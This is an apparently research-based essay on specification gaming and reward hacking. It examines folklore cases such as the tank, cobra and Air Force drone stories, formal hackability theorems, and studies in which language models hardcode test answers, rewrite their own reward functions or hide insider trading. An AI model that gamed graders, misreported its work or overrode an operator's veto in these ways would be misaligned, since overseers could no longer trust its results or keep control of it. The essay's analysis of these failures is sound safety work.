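In the usual version of the tank story, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did well on photographs left out of its training, then failed in the Pentagon's tests. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the pictures of empty woods on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

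Branwen collected versions of the tank story going back to the early 1990s and found that they differ on almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. In some versions they are in sunshine instead of under cloud. The researchers discover the mistake within hours, in later tests, or during a failed demonstration to the military. Citations tend to lead back to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. *Detecting Tanks*, another attempt to find the source, also quotes this article. The Dreyfuses call the story a "legend" there, but Hubert left that word out when he retold it in a book the same year.

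Branwen did find a real project. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at the company Philco-Ford. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and he mentioned no failure.

The computer scientist Edward Fredkin gave another clue in a 2013 email. About fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks. He objected that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He didn't say that anyone had tested this. Branwen thinks the talk was about Kanal and Randall's work, and that people who repeated Fredkin's objection gradually turned it into a result. This is plausible, but Fredkin didn't name the speaker.

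If Branwen has identified the right project, brightness is an unlikely explanation. Kanal and Randall appear to have processed their pictures with a Laplacian, which compares each point with its surroundings. A common form adds up the brightness of a point's four neighbours and subtracts four times its own. Making the whole picture 10 units brighter adds 40 and then subtracts 40, so the result doesn't change. Shadows would still show up after this step, so versions of the story that depend on shadows remain possible.

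A story without a researcher, a date or a report shouldn't count as a documented case, although nobody can rule out that an army project once failed in this way. Even if the story were true, it would be a poor example of specification gaming, because the network's score would have fallen as soon as the weather changed. The fault would have been in the training pictures, as with the agent that followed the wrong guide through the coloured spheres.

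The same kind of mistake certainly happens. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, has described a project to recognise 54 classes of insects. His students photographed one class at a time, in alcohol, and different bubbles formed on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the image areas it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles instead of the insects. Photographing the insects in random order would have prevented this.

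Retelling can also make a deliberate demonstration look like an accident. One popular article describes a network that learned to tell wolves from dogs by detecting snow. According to Branwen, the researchers trained the bad classifier on purpose, to test whether people could spot its fault.

### Cobras in Delhi

In the story of the Delhi cobras, British officials paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras for the reward, and the breeders released their snakes when the officials stopped paying. *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (Le Breton, 2024) traces the term "cobra effect" to a 2001 book by the German economist Horst Siebert and finds little evidence that the events happened. *Cobra skin and rat tails* (The Week, 2019) calls the story apocryphal.

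British India did have snake bounties. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* describes one in the Madras Presidency, in the south, which began paying two annas per venomous snake in 1872. The monthly count rose from 74 snakes to 425,057 within a year. In May 1873 the government halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. A newspaper reported an allegation that people were breeding cobras but doubted it because the countryside seemed to have an unlimited supply.

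Officials in Bombay took the idea more seriously. In 1877 they argued that a higher reward would encourage breeding, though they cited no case of it. Ten years later they asked the Bombay Natural History Society about it. The society's secretary replied that breeding was "highly improbable" and that, as far as he knew, cobras had never bred in captivity. He thought the rumour came from people who collected wild eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young snakes earned a reward. He wanted the government to encourage the egg collecting, which makes sense, since most of those eggs would otherwise have hatched in the wild.

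In 1891 Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser to the British government on India, added that venomous snakes grew too slowly for breeding to pay. He supported bounties, so he had a reason to play down abuse, but his argument is consistent with what the naturalists had said.

The Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. None of the old documents it quotes mentions breeders releasing their snakes, which is the part that gives the story its moral. The Society is a conservation group that wants people to stop using the term, and it doesn't examine Delhi's records, so its conclusion that the events almost certainly never happened is a little too strong. Its sources are still much better than those offered for the Delhi story.

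### The drone that turned on its operator

The drone story is recent enough to trace to one speech, which Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. According to PolitiFact, he described a simulated test in which a drone had to destroy missile sites but needed a human's final approval. In his account, training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was preferred, so it attacked the operator who was refusing permission.

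The Society published a summary, and the story spread widely. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that on 2 June the Society added a notice saying that Hamilton had misspoken and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator* adds that the Air Force said the remarks had been taken out of context. These explanations don't fit together very well, since the Society attributes the story to Hamilton's mistake and the Air Force to how his audience took his remarks, but both deny that the test took place.

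Hamilton told Vice, through the Society, that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise that the outcome was plausible. A reward that would favour this outcome is easy to invent. If each of ten sites is worth 10 points and the operator forbids four of the strikes, an obedient drone earns 60 points. A drone that first kills the operator can strike all ten sites and earn 100, unless the designer has set a penalty for the killing.

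However, this calculation doesn't show whether a learning algorithm would ever find the strategy. Agents in NetHack had been able to fake a meeting with the Oracle for years before Motif's extra rewards led one to do it. Nobody ran the experiment needed to find out whether the drone would have discovered its exploit.

### What a list of successes leaves out

Even a collection with perfect sources would be a poor guide to how often gaming happens. Krakovna's list includes only cases in which a system clearly gamed its objective, so it doesn't count training runs without gaming. If one laboratory finds ten exploits in 20 training runs and another finds ten in 10,000, each can add ten entries to the list, although the first laboratory's rate is 500 times as high.

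The growth of a list is just as hard to interpret. More entries may mean that systems game their objectives more often, or that researchers are running more experiments or submitting more examples. Lists also undercount gaming because they leave out exploits that nobody noticed.

One well-documented case is enough to show that gaming is possible, and a collection of fifty different ones reveals kinds of loophole that a designer might not have considered.

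To estimate a rate, researchers also have to count the attempts in which nothing went wrong. Jacob and Levitt did this for classrooms, and METR did it for o3's test runs. Even a count that finds no gaming is useful. If 300 independent runs contain no exploit, the true rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1%, 300 runs would all be free of exploits only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This assumes that the researchers would have noticed an exploit.

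A rate still applies only to the tasks that produced it, as METR's very different figures for o3 showed.

### The dispute over staged tests

Many of the rates of misconduct reported for language models come from tests that researchers designed to provoke it. Critics object that some of the prompts practically invite misconduct. In the Palisade chess study by Bondarenko and colleagues, for example, the model had to beat an opponent it had no realistic chance of beating fairly. Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with the ape language studies of the 1970s, and warn against reading human-like strategy into behaviour without proper controls.

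Dharna and colleagues largely avoid such objections by leaving out most staged demonstrations, such as one in which a model acted as a stock trader in a simulated company, traded on inside information and tried to cover it up. But they also give up the main advantage of a staged test, which is that someone can repeat it, change one condition and count the results.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of behaviours that could make AI systems hard to control. Only two concerned reward hacking, the chess study and *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). In the latter, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that became progressively easier to game. Some models went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened in fewer than 1%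 of cases in the test environments, but retraining the models and training them to be harmless did not eliminate it.

Three of the reviewers scored each study separately on three questions and settled differences by majority vote.

| Question | Bondarenko and colleagues | Denison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does the study measure what it claims to measure? | Reasonable | Caution |
| Does it cover the important aspects of the behaviour? | Caution | Caution |
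| Would the findings hold in real use? | Caution | Caution |

The reviewers counted a study as speculative if it had any score of "insufficient", and as strong evidence if it had at least two scores of "reasonable". Both studies of reward hacking fell in between, so the reviewers called the evidence for it "weakly plausible". The term means that the evidence points towards the behaviour but has serious limitations, and it is not an estimate of probability. They criticised the chess study for questionable prompting and for trying too few prompts. Their main concern about the other study was that its sequence of training tasks might never arise naturally.

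One reviewer thought the chess study failed to measure what it claimed to, and if a second had agreed, the study would have been rated speculative. All three reviewers agreed on 60% of the scores across the 19 studies, but much of that agreement could have come from chance, since 79% of the individual ratings were "caution". On one standard measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.24. They scored 0.67 on another measure, which they prefer and which handles such lopsided ratings better.

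Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence and concede that this favours striking positive results. They stopped searching in August 2025, before ImpossibleBench and CheatBench appeared, and mostly excluded blog posts. Their verdict is a fair assessment of two early studies, but there is now much more evidence that language models game tests. The doubt about real use also applies to many of the newer studies.

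Testing several prompts, as Phan and colleagues did with their chess test, is a better response to the critics than dropping staged tests, because it shows how much of the behaviour depends on the wording.

### What fifty loopholes show about patching

Krakovna argues that simply closing each loophole doesn't scale, and points to fifty loopholes that were each obvious in hindsight. Branwen makes a similar point about hindsight, and adds that a wrong reward becomes more harmful as the algorithm optimizing it improves.

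One objection to Krakovna's conclusion is that researchers did close most of these loopholes. Sims let his creatures fall before he measured them, Whidden raised his novelty threshold, and the Lego arm ended up stacking bricks reliably. The fifty examples also come from many projects. If fifty teams each fixed one loophole, patching worked for every team. The conclusion would follow more directly if one team had fixed fifty loopholes and was still finding more.

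Some projects did need repeated repairs. Whidden's Pokémon agent also avoided a penalty for losing battles by not pressing the button that continued the game after a loss. When Taylor and Massey tried to recreate Sims's creatures in 2001, they had to add many different checks because the creatures kept breaking the physics simulator. Punch's collaborators gave up after getting a second impossible arrangement of atoms.

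A simple model makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose a project starts with one loophole, and each repair exposes r new ones on average. The expected number of repairs is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

when r is less than 1. With r = 0.5, the team needs two repairs on average, and with r = 0.9 it needs ten. If r is above 1, the expected number of repairs has no limit. Krakovna's list can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it records exploits without a full history of the repairs that followed.

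The reported successes don't settle whether patching works, either. A repair seems to have held if nobody noticed another exploit, and published accounts may leave out failed attempts. Most of the repairs were also in games or simulations, where a designer could watch the failure and easily start again. Patching is a much worse plan if the first exploit breaks a fusion machine or blinds patients.

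Researchers could estimate r by logging every exploit and repair on the same task while a separate team searched for loopholes the designers had missed. They could then repeat the work with stronger optimisers. If new exploits became and stayed rare, patching would look adequate for that kind of task. If stronger optimisers kept finding more, that would be much better evidence for Krakovna's view than a longer list of examples.

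Her claim about hindsight needs a different test, in which designers list every loophole they can think of before training begins. The share of later exploits missing from their lists would measure how much they failed to foresee.

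## What the cases share and where they differ

The table sets ten of the cases side by side, along with what people did about each exploit.

| Case | Intended goal | Proxy | Optimiser | Exploit | How someone noticed | Repair | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | Finish the race | Game score | Reinforcement learning | Circled for reappearing targets | Visible in its play | None reported | – |
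| Lego arm | Stack two bricks | Height of a brick's bottom face | Reinforcement learning | Flipped the brick | Visible on video | Redesigned reward | Yes |
| Evolved radio | Generate a steady signal | Output over 2 milliseconds | Evolutionary algorithm | Amplified signals from nearby computers | Oscilloscope | None reported | – |
| Robot hand | Grasp an object | People's choices between clips | Reinforcement learning | Moved in front of the object | Not reported | Lines that showed depth | Reportedly |
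| Digital organisms | Keep replication from speeding up | Replication rate in a test | Natural selection | Stopped replicating when tested | Rates rose outside the test | Random test inputs, then tracking of ancestors | Only the second |
| NetHack agent | Reach the Oracle | How a nearby character is displayed | Reinforcement learning | Hallucinated the Oracle | Researchers examined its behaviour | Success doesn't count while hallucinating | Yes |
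| Llama 4 Maverick | Show how good a released model is | Visitors' votes | Meta | Entered a different version, tuned for voters | Meta's announcement mentioned it | Released version listed, rules tightened | Only for the mismatch |
| Columbia University | Good teaching | Reported share of small classes | The university | Reported too high a share | A professor counted enrolments | Standard data published, measure later dropped | Yes, for this figure |
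| Volkswagen | Clean exhaust on the road | Laboratory emissions | The company | Full controls ran only in tests | Instruments on moving cars | Software update | No, so regulators changed the tests |
| Hanoi rat bounty | Fewer rats | Rat tails | Residents | Released tailless rats and bred more | Officials saw rats without tails | Bounty ended | Yes, but it also ended the incentive to kill rats |

Wherever the discovery is documented, somebody looked at something other than the score. The score alone usually looked like success.

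### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this pattern into a mathematical definition. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true value.

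In a five-minute game of the invented boat race described earlier, the boat has three possible policies. The true value is 1 if the boat finishes and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Points | Points if each target scores only once | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finish | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1 |
| Loop | 15,000 | 300 | 0 |

With the ordinary score, a boat that switches from finishing to looping gets more points but lowers the true value, so the score is hackable. Switching from idling to looping doesn't count as hacking, because the true value was already zero and doesn't fall. If idling and looping were the only two policies, the score would be unhackable, even though most people would still say that a looping boat was gaming it.

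If each target gives points only once, switching between the three policies never raises the score while lowering the true value. The repaired score ranks looping above idling, which the true value does not, but that difference is harmless here.

The repaired score becomes hackable once the boat can act at random. Suppose a fourth policy finishes the race 5% of the time and otherwise idles. It earns 200 points on average and has a true value of 0.05. Switching from this policy to looping raises the points to 300 but lowers the true value to zero.

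Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose their actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

The reason is geometric. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these frequencies in which reward increases. If the two directions differ at all, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other, and such a step is always possible when the policy's action probabilities can vary freely. Ruling out bad policies doesn't help, because the same result holds for the set of policies that come close to the best proxy score.

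However, Skalse and colleagues showed that a useful unhackable proxy always exists if the boat has only a fixed list of policies, with a minor exception that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later pointed out. The proof fails if the frequencies for all the policies lie on a single line, as they would for idling, finishing and a random choice between them. A reward can rank points on a line only in order along the line, in the reverse order, or as all equal. The three-policy example is unaffected because looping takes the boat to places that the other policies don't visit.

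Skalse and colleagues also describe a robot that can clean three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, even though this leaves out the kitchen. Rewarding it for the attic alone is unsafe, because the robot would then earn more for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, a designer can leave things out of a reward if together they matter no more than any single thing that remains.

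*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to agents that plan in a faulty simulator, such as the learned version of Doom in which fireballs disappeared. A simulator is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in it but lower in the real environment. Exploitability, too, is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies. Unlike with rewards, a short list of policies doesn't guarantee that a useful, safe simulator exists.

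### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem shows that a harmful switch exists, but not that a learning algorithm will find it or that the switch will do much damage. Even if the random boat had only a one in a thousand chance of finishing, switching from its policy to looping would still make the score hackable. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

The definition also counts good behaviour that earns a low score. A robot that solved climate change instead of washing dishes would have a low proxy score and a high true value, but a dishwashing robot finding that policy is not a practical concern. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so can't be optimised safely. Their theorem does imply that a learned reward is hackable if it is even slightly wrong. It is much less certain that such rewards can't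 be optimised safely, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people have usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a less demanding definition in *Correlated Proxies*. They start with a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour before anyone optimises the proxy. A reasonable proxy must correlate positively with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved.

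If the base policy in CoastRunners is ordinary human play, players' scores probably rise as they get further round the course, and a boat that circles endlessly does worse than they do. This is reward hacking under both definitions. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models, where the score tracks real quality early in training but can stop tracking it later.

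What counts under the new definition depends heavily on the choice of base policy. The evolved radio wouldn't count, because it began as a random circuit that didn't oscillate and ended up no worse an oscillator. Falsified ambulance times in England wouldn't count either if the service as a whole became faster. Both are still specification gaming in the ordinary sense. The definition is better suited to deciding whether optimisation did net harm than whether anyone exploited the measure.

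### Four ways a measure stops working

Neither definition explains why the proxy and the goal came apart. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

**Regressional.** Selecting for a high score also selects for luck. In the simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so the highest scorers tend to have had favourable noise. Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena is an example, because Meta could choose the luckiest of its private variants.

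*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest mechanism to deal with, because a statistician can estimate the luck and subtract it. The corrected score doesn't show which variant is best, though. Manheim and Garrabrant say the effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that optimising a measure too hard can be either useless or harmful, depending on how common extreme gaps between the measure and the goal are. Sakana's CUDA kernels illustrate the harmful case, because an occasional faulty kernel could appear far faster than any correct one.

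**Extremal.** A relationship that holds in ordinary conditions can break down in unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant cite an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The CoastRunners case fits this pattern well. The score was a reasonable guide to racing as long as the boat was driven the way people race, but the algorithm found a way of playing that few racers would choose.

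In **causal** cases, a measure can go together with the goal without producing it. The Lego arm, for example, raised the brick's bottom face by flipping the brick instead of lifting it. Similarly, Gao and colleagues note that a language model's informative answers may tend to be longer, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.

In **adversarial** cases, someone with different goals exploits the measure. Hanoi's officials wanted fewer rats, while the people selling tails wanted money. Manheim and Garrabrant use the Delhi cobras as their example, which they call a "supposed" case. The evidence for Hanoi is much better.

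Many cases fit more than one mechanism. The boat is also a causal case, because hitting the same three targets raised its score without moving it along the course. Volkswagen's case is adversarial because the company had its own reasons for wanting a low reading. It is also causal, because the software lowered the laboratory result without cleaning the exhaust on the road. The overlap is unsurprising, since the adversarial category describes who is exploiting the measure and the other three describe how the measure fails.

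### Whether stronger optimisers game more

If every imperfect proxy rewards some harmful change in behaviour, a stronger optimiser might be more likely to find it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic test of this idea. The researchers wrote nine faulty proxies for simulations of traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak and blood glucose control, and for the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave a goal the wrong weight, some substituted a different quantity, and some measured only part of the area that mattered. The researchers then trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy.

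The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. One traffic simulation used high average speed as a proxy for a short average commute. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly, but larger ones kept the average speed high by stopping the car on the ramp.

A made-up example shows why this worked. Suppose 20 cars on the highway slow from 30 to 27 metres per second when another car merges at 25. The average speed of all 21 cars is then about 26.9. If the merging car instead stops and never reaches its destination, the others continue at 30 and the average rises to about 28.6.

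This is good evidence that a larger system may behave badly even when a smaller one behaves well. It is weaker evidence about how often greater capability makes things worse, because the researchers wrote the faulty proxies themselves. One of the five failures is also debatable. The glucose agent reduced a patient's health risk but used more insulin, which Pan and colleagues counted as a failure because they assumed the patient's real goal was to lower costs. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same kind of simulation with health as the true goal and cost as the proxy.

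In Riverraid, greater ability mostly helped. The proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks survived longer and also scored more points in the game. (Some agents did find a bug that kept the plane from moving.)

Later studies of language models have had mixed results. Reasoning training raised the rate of gaming in all four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared. In the coding experiments from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited the grader 8% of the time, compared with 45–50% for models with 7 or 8 billion.

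By contrast, *EvilGenie* found no significant trend in gaming over time across the models it tested, and a downward trend among Anthropic's reasoning models. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models gamed their rewards less, but the 32-billion-parameter model did so 11.9% of the time even under the best conditions.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) gave coding agents 30 projects, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. They passed nearly all the visible tests but fewer of the hidden ones. This gap was smaller for stronger models and grew with project size. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for projects under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for those over 25,000.

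Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the answers to the visible tests, which is clearly gaming. However, a weak programmer can build features that work separately but fail when combined, without trying to exploit anything. Some of the stronger models' advantage may therefore come from better programming.

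The difference between these results is better explained by whether the exploit scores higher than the best honest solution. In CoastRunners and the traffic simulation it did, so the score gave a stronger optimiser no incentive to return to the intended behaviour. In most coding tasks, an honest solution also gets full marks, so a model that can write one can't score higher by cheating.

*EvilGenie* provides some evidence for this explanation. Three coding agents attempted 145 clear problems and nine ambiguous ones, where the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. The agents wrote test answers directly into their code in 4 of 435 attempts on the clear problems (about 1%) and 9 of 27 attempts on the ambiguous ones (33%). The second sample is small, but the difference is very large. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most models cheated more as tasks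 became harder.

*EvilGenie* acknowledges that a more capable model may cheat less on today's tests and still cheat on harder ones. Stronger optimisers don't always game more, but a lower rate of gaming on a fixed benchmark isn't good evidence that the tendency has gone away.

### Knowledge, rules and harm

The formal definitions consider only the proxy and the true value, so they treat a flipped brick and a rigged diesel car alike. For most other purposes, the differences between the two cases matter a great deal.

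The Lego arm had no information about what its designers wanted beyond the reward they gave it, while Volkswagen knew that regulators wanted clean exhaust on the road. Language models fall somewhere in between, since they can often identify a shortcut as unwanted but may not take this into account when they act. This difference affects which repairs are possible. Telling GPT-6 Astra not to cheat greatly reduced its cheating, but the boat could not have followed such an instruction.

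An exploit can also mislead people without anyone intending it, as happened with the robot hand and the digital organisms, whereas Volkswagen designed its software to deceive. Anyone watching the boat could see that it wasn't racing.

Some institutional exploits were illegal, while others were within the rules. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to crimes, and a court sent the former dean of Temple's business school to prison. But Clemson was free to trim its classes to 19 students, and Chatbot Arena had no specific rule against customised models. Punishment can deter fraud, but it can do little about exploits that the rules allow.

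The harm often fell on people who had not chosen the proxy. Volkswagen's cars polluted other people's air, and English eye patients lost their sight while a hospital met its target for new appointments. When a game agent exploited a flaw in its objective, the harm fell mostly on the researchers, who had good reason to fix the problem quickly. This may partly explain why laboratory exploits tended to be short-lived, while the gaming at Wells Fargo went on for more than a decade.

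The proxies also differed in how good they were at first. A rat's tail was decent evidence of a dead rat until Hanoi started paying for tails, and the laboratory emissions test was more informative to regulators before cars could recognise it. These cases fit Goodhart's law closely. The check for the Oracle in NetHack, by contrast, was faulty from the start, and a careful tester could have found the fault in advance. Whether tails stayed good evidence depended on how people responded to the bounty, which is much harder to test beforehand.

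### How the repairs compare

**Changing the measure** works best when the designer can state exactly what was missing, as with the requirement that the NetHack agent not be hallucinating. The new measure can also be gamed. When Krcah changed how he measured the height of a jump, his creatures evolved a different trick. Potential-based shaping prevents added rewards from creating loops, but it can't correct a main reward that is wrong.

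A guarantee is easier to get if it covers fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a faulty reward, and proves under certain assumptions that the best policy for the corrected reward is no worse than a chosen reference policy. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out because the guarantee compares only two policies. The guarantee is still useful if the reference policy is good.

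**Closing the environment** means making the exploit impossible without changing the scoring. For example, a new boundary kept StarCraft's built-in player from fighting for the trained agents. Repairs like this are often easy and reliable, but they block only specific exploits. Making test files read-only stops a model from editing them, but not from memorising the answers.

**Adding a judge** helps if the judge looks at something the score leaves out. In *EvilGenie*, a GPT-5 judge that read each solution caught all the known cases of gaming or other unwanted shortcuts on the clear problems and raised one false alarm. Hidden tests were less reliable, rejecting some honest solutions with small mistakes and passing three that relied on shortcuts. There were only 12 known cases, too few to rank the best judges.

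Those judges inspected only finished work. If a company trains a model on a judge's verdicts, those verdicts become another proxy. All the reward models Liu and colleagues tested had weaknesses that such training could exploit.

**Auditing** is most useful against false records. Retests in Chicago confirmed which classes had suspicious gains, and road tests exposed Volkswagen. Auditing doesn't help when the figures are accurate, as Clemson's class sizes were. Automatic audits of AI systems have had mixed results. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each of their detectors scored close to chance or below it on at least one of five tasks.

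**Lowering the stakes** weakens the reason to game any part of the measure, including parts that nobody has thought to check. Wells Fargo ended product sales goals for branch staff, and in Holmström and Milgrom's model a fixed salary is sometimes better than a bonus. But people may also put less effort into what the target was meant to encourage.

A designer can get a similar effect with an algorithm by limiting how far optimisation moves it from familiar behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this distance with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which compares how often the new policy and the base policy take each action in each situation. If the new policy kept only a particular half of what the base policy does, in the same proportions, χ² would be 1; if it kept only a fifth, χ² would be 4.

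Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations. They proved that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward might fall. The proxy gain is the same in both cases, but the second policy has moved further into situations where the correlation may not hold.

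They then tested this limit in five settings, three of them adapted from Pan and colleagues. The table gives the true reward, and higher numbers are better. For the language model, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy with no limit | Proxy with the χ² limit | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
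| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes in a gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy did worse than the base policy in every setting without a limit and better in every setting with one, although the gains in the pandemic and language model settings were small. These results slightly overstate how well the limit would work in practice, because the researchers chose its best strength using the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy wouldn't have. However, they also found that a fairly wide range of strengths worked.

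The method needs a decent base policy to stay close to. Traffic engineers can start from the way people already drive. But Layzell's search began with random circuits that didn't oscillate, so staying close to them would have prevented it from finding the real oscillators as well as the radios.
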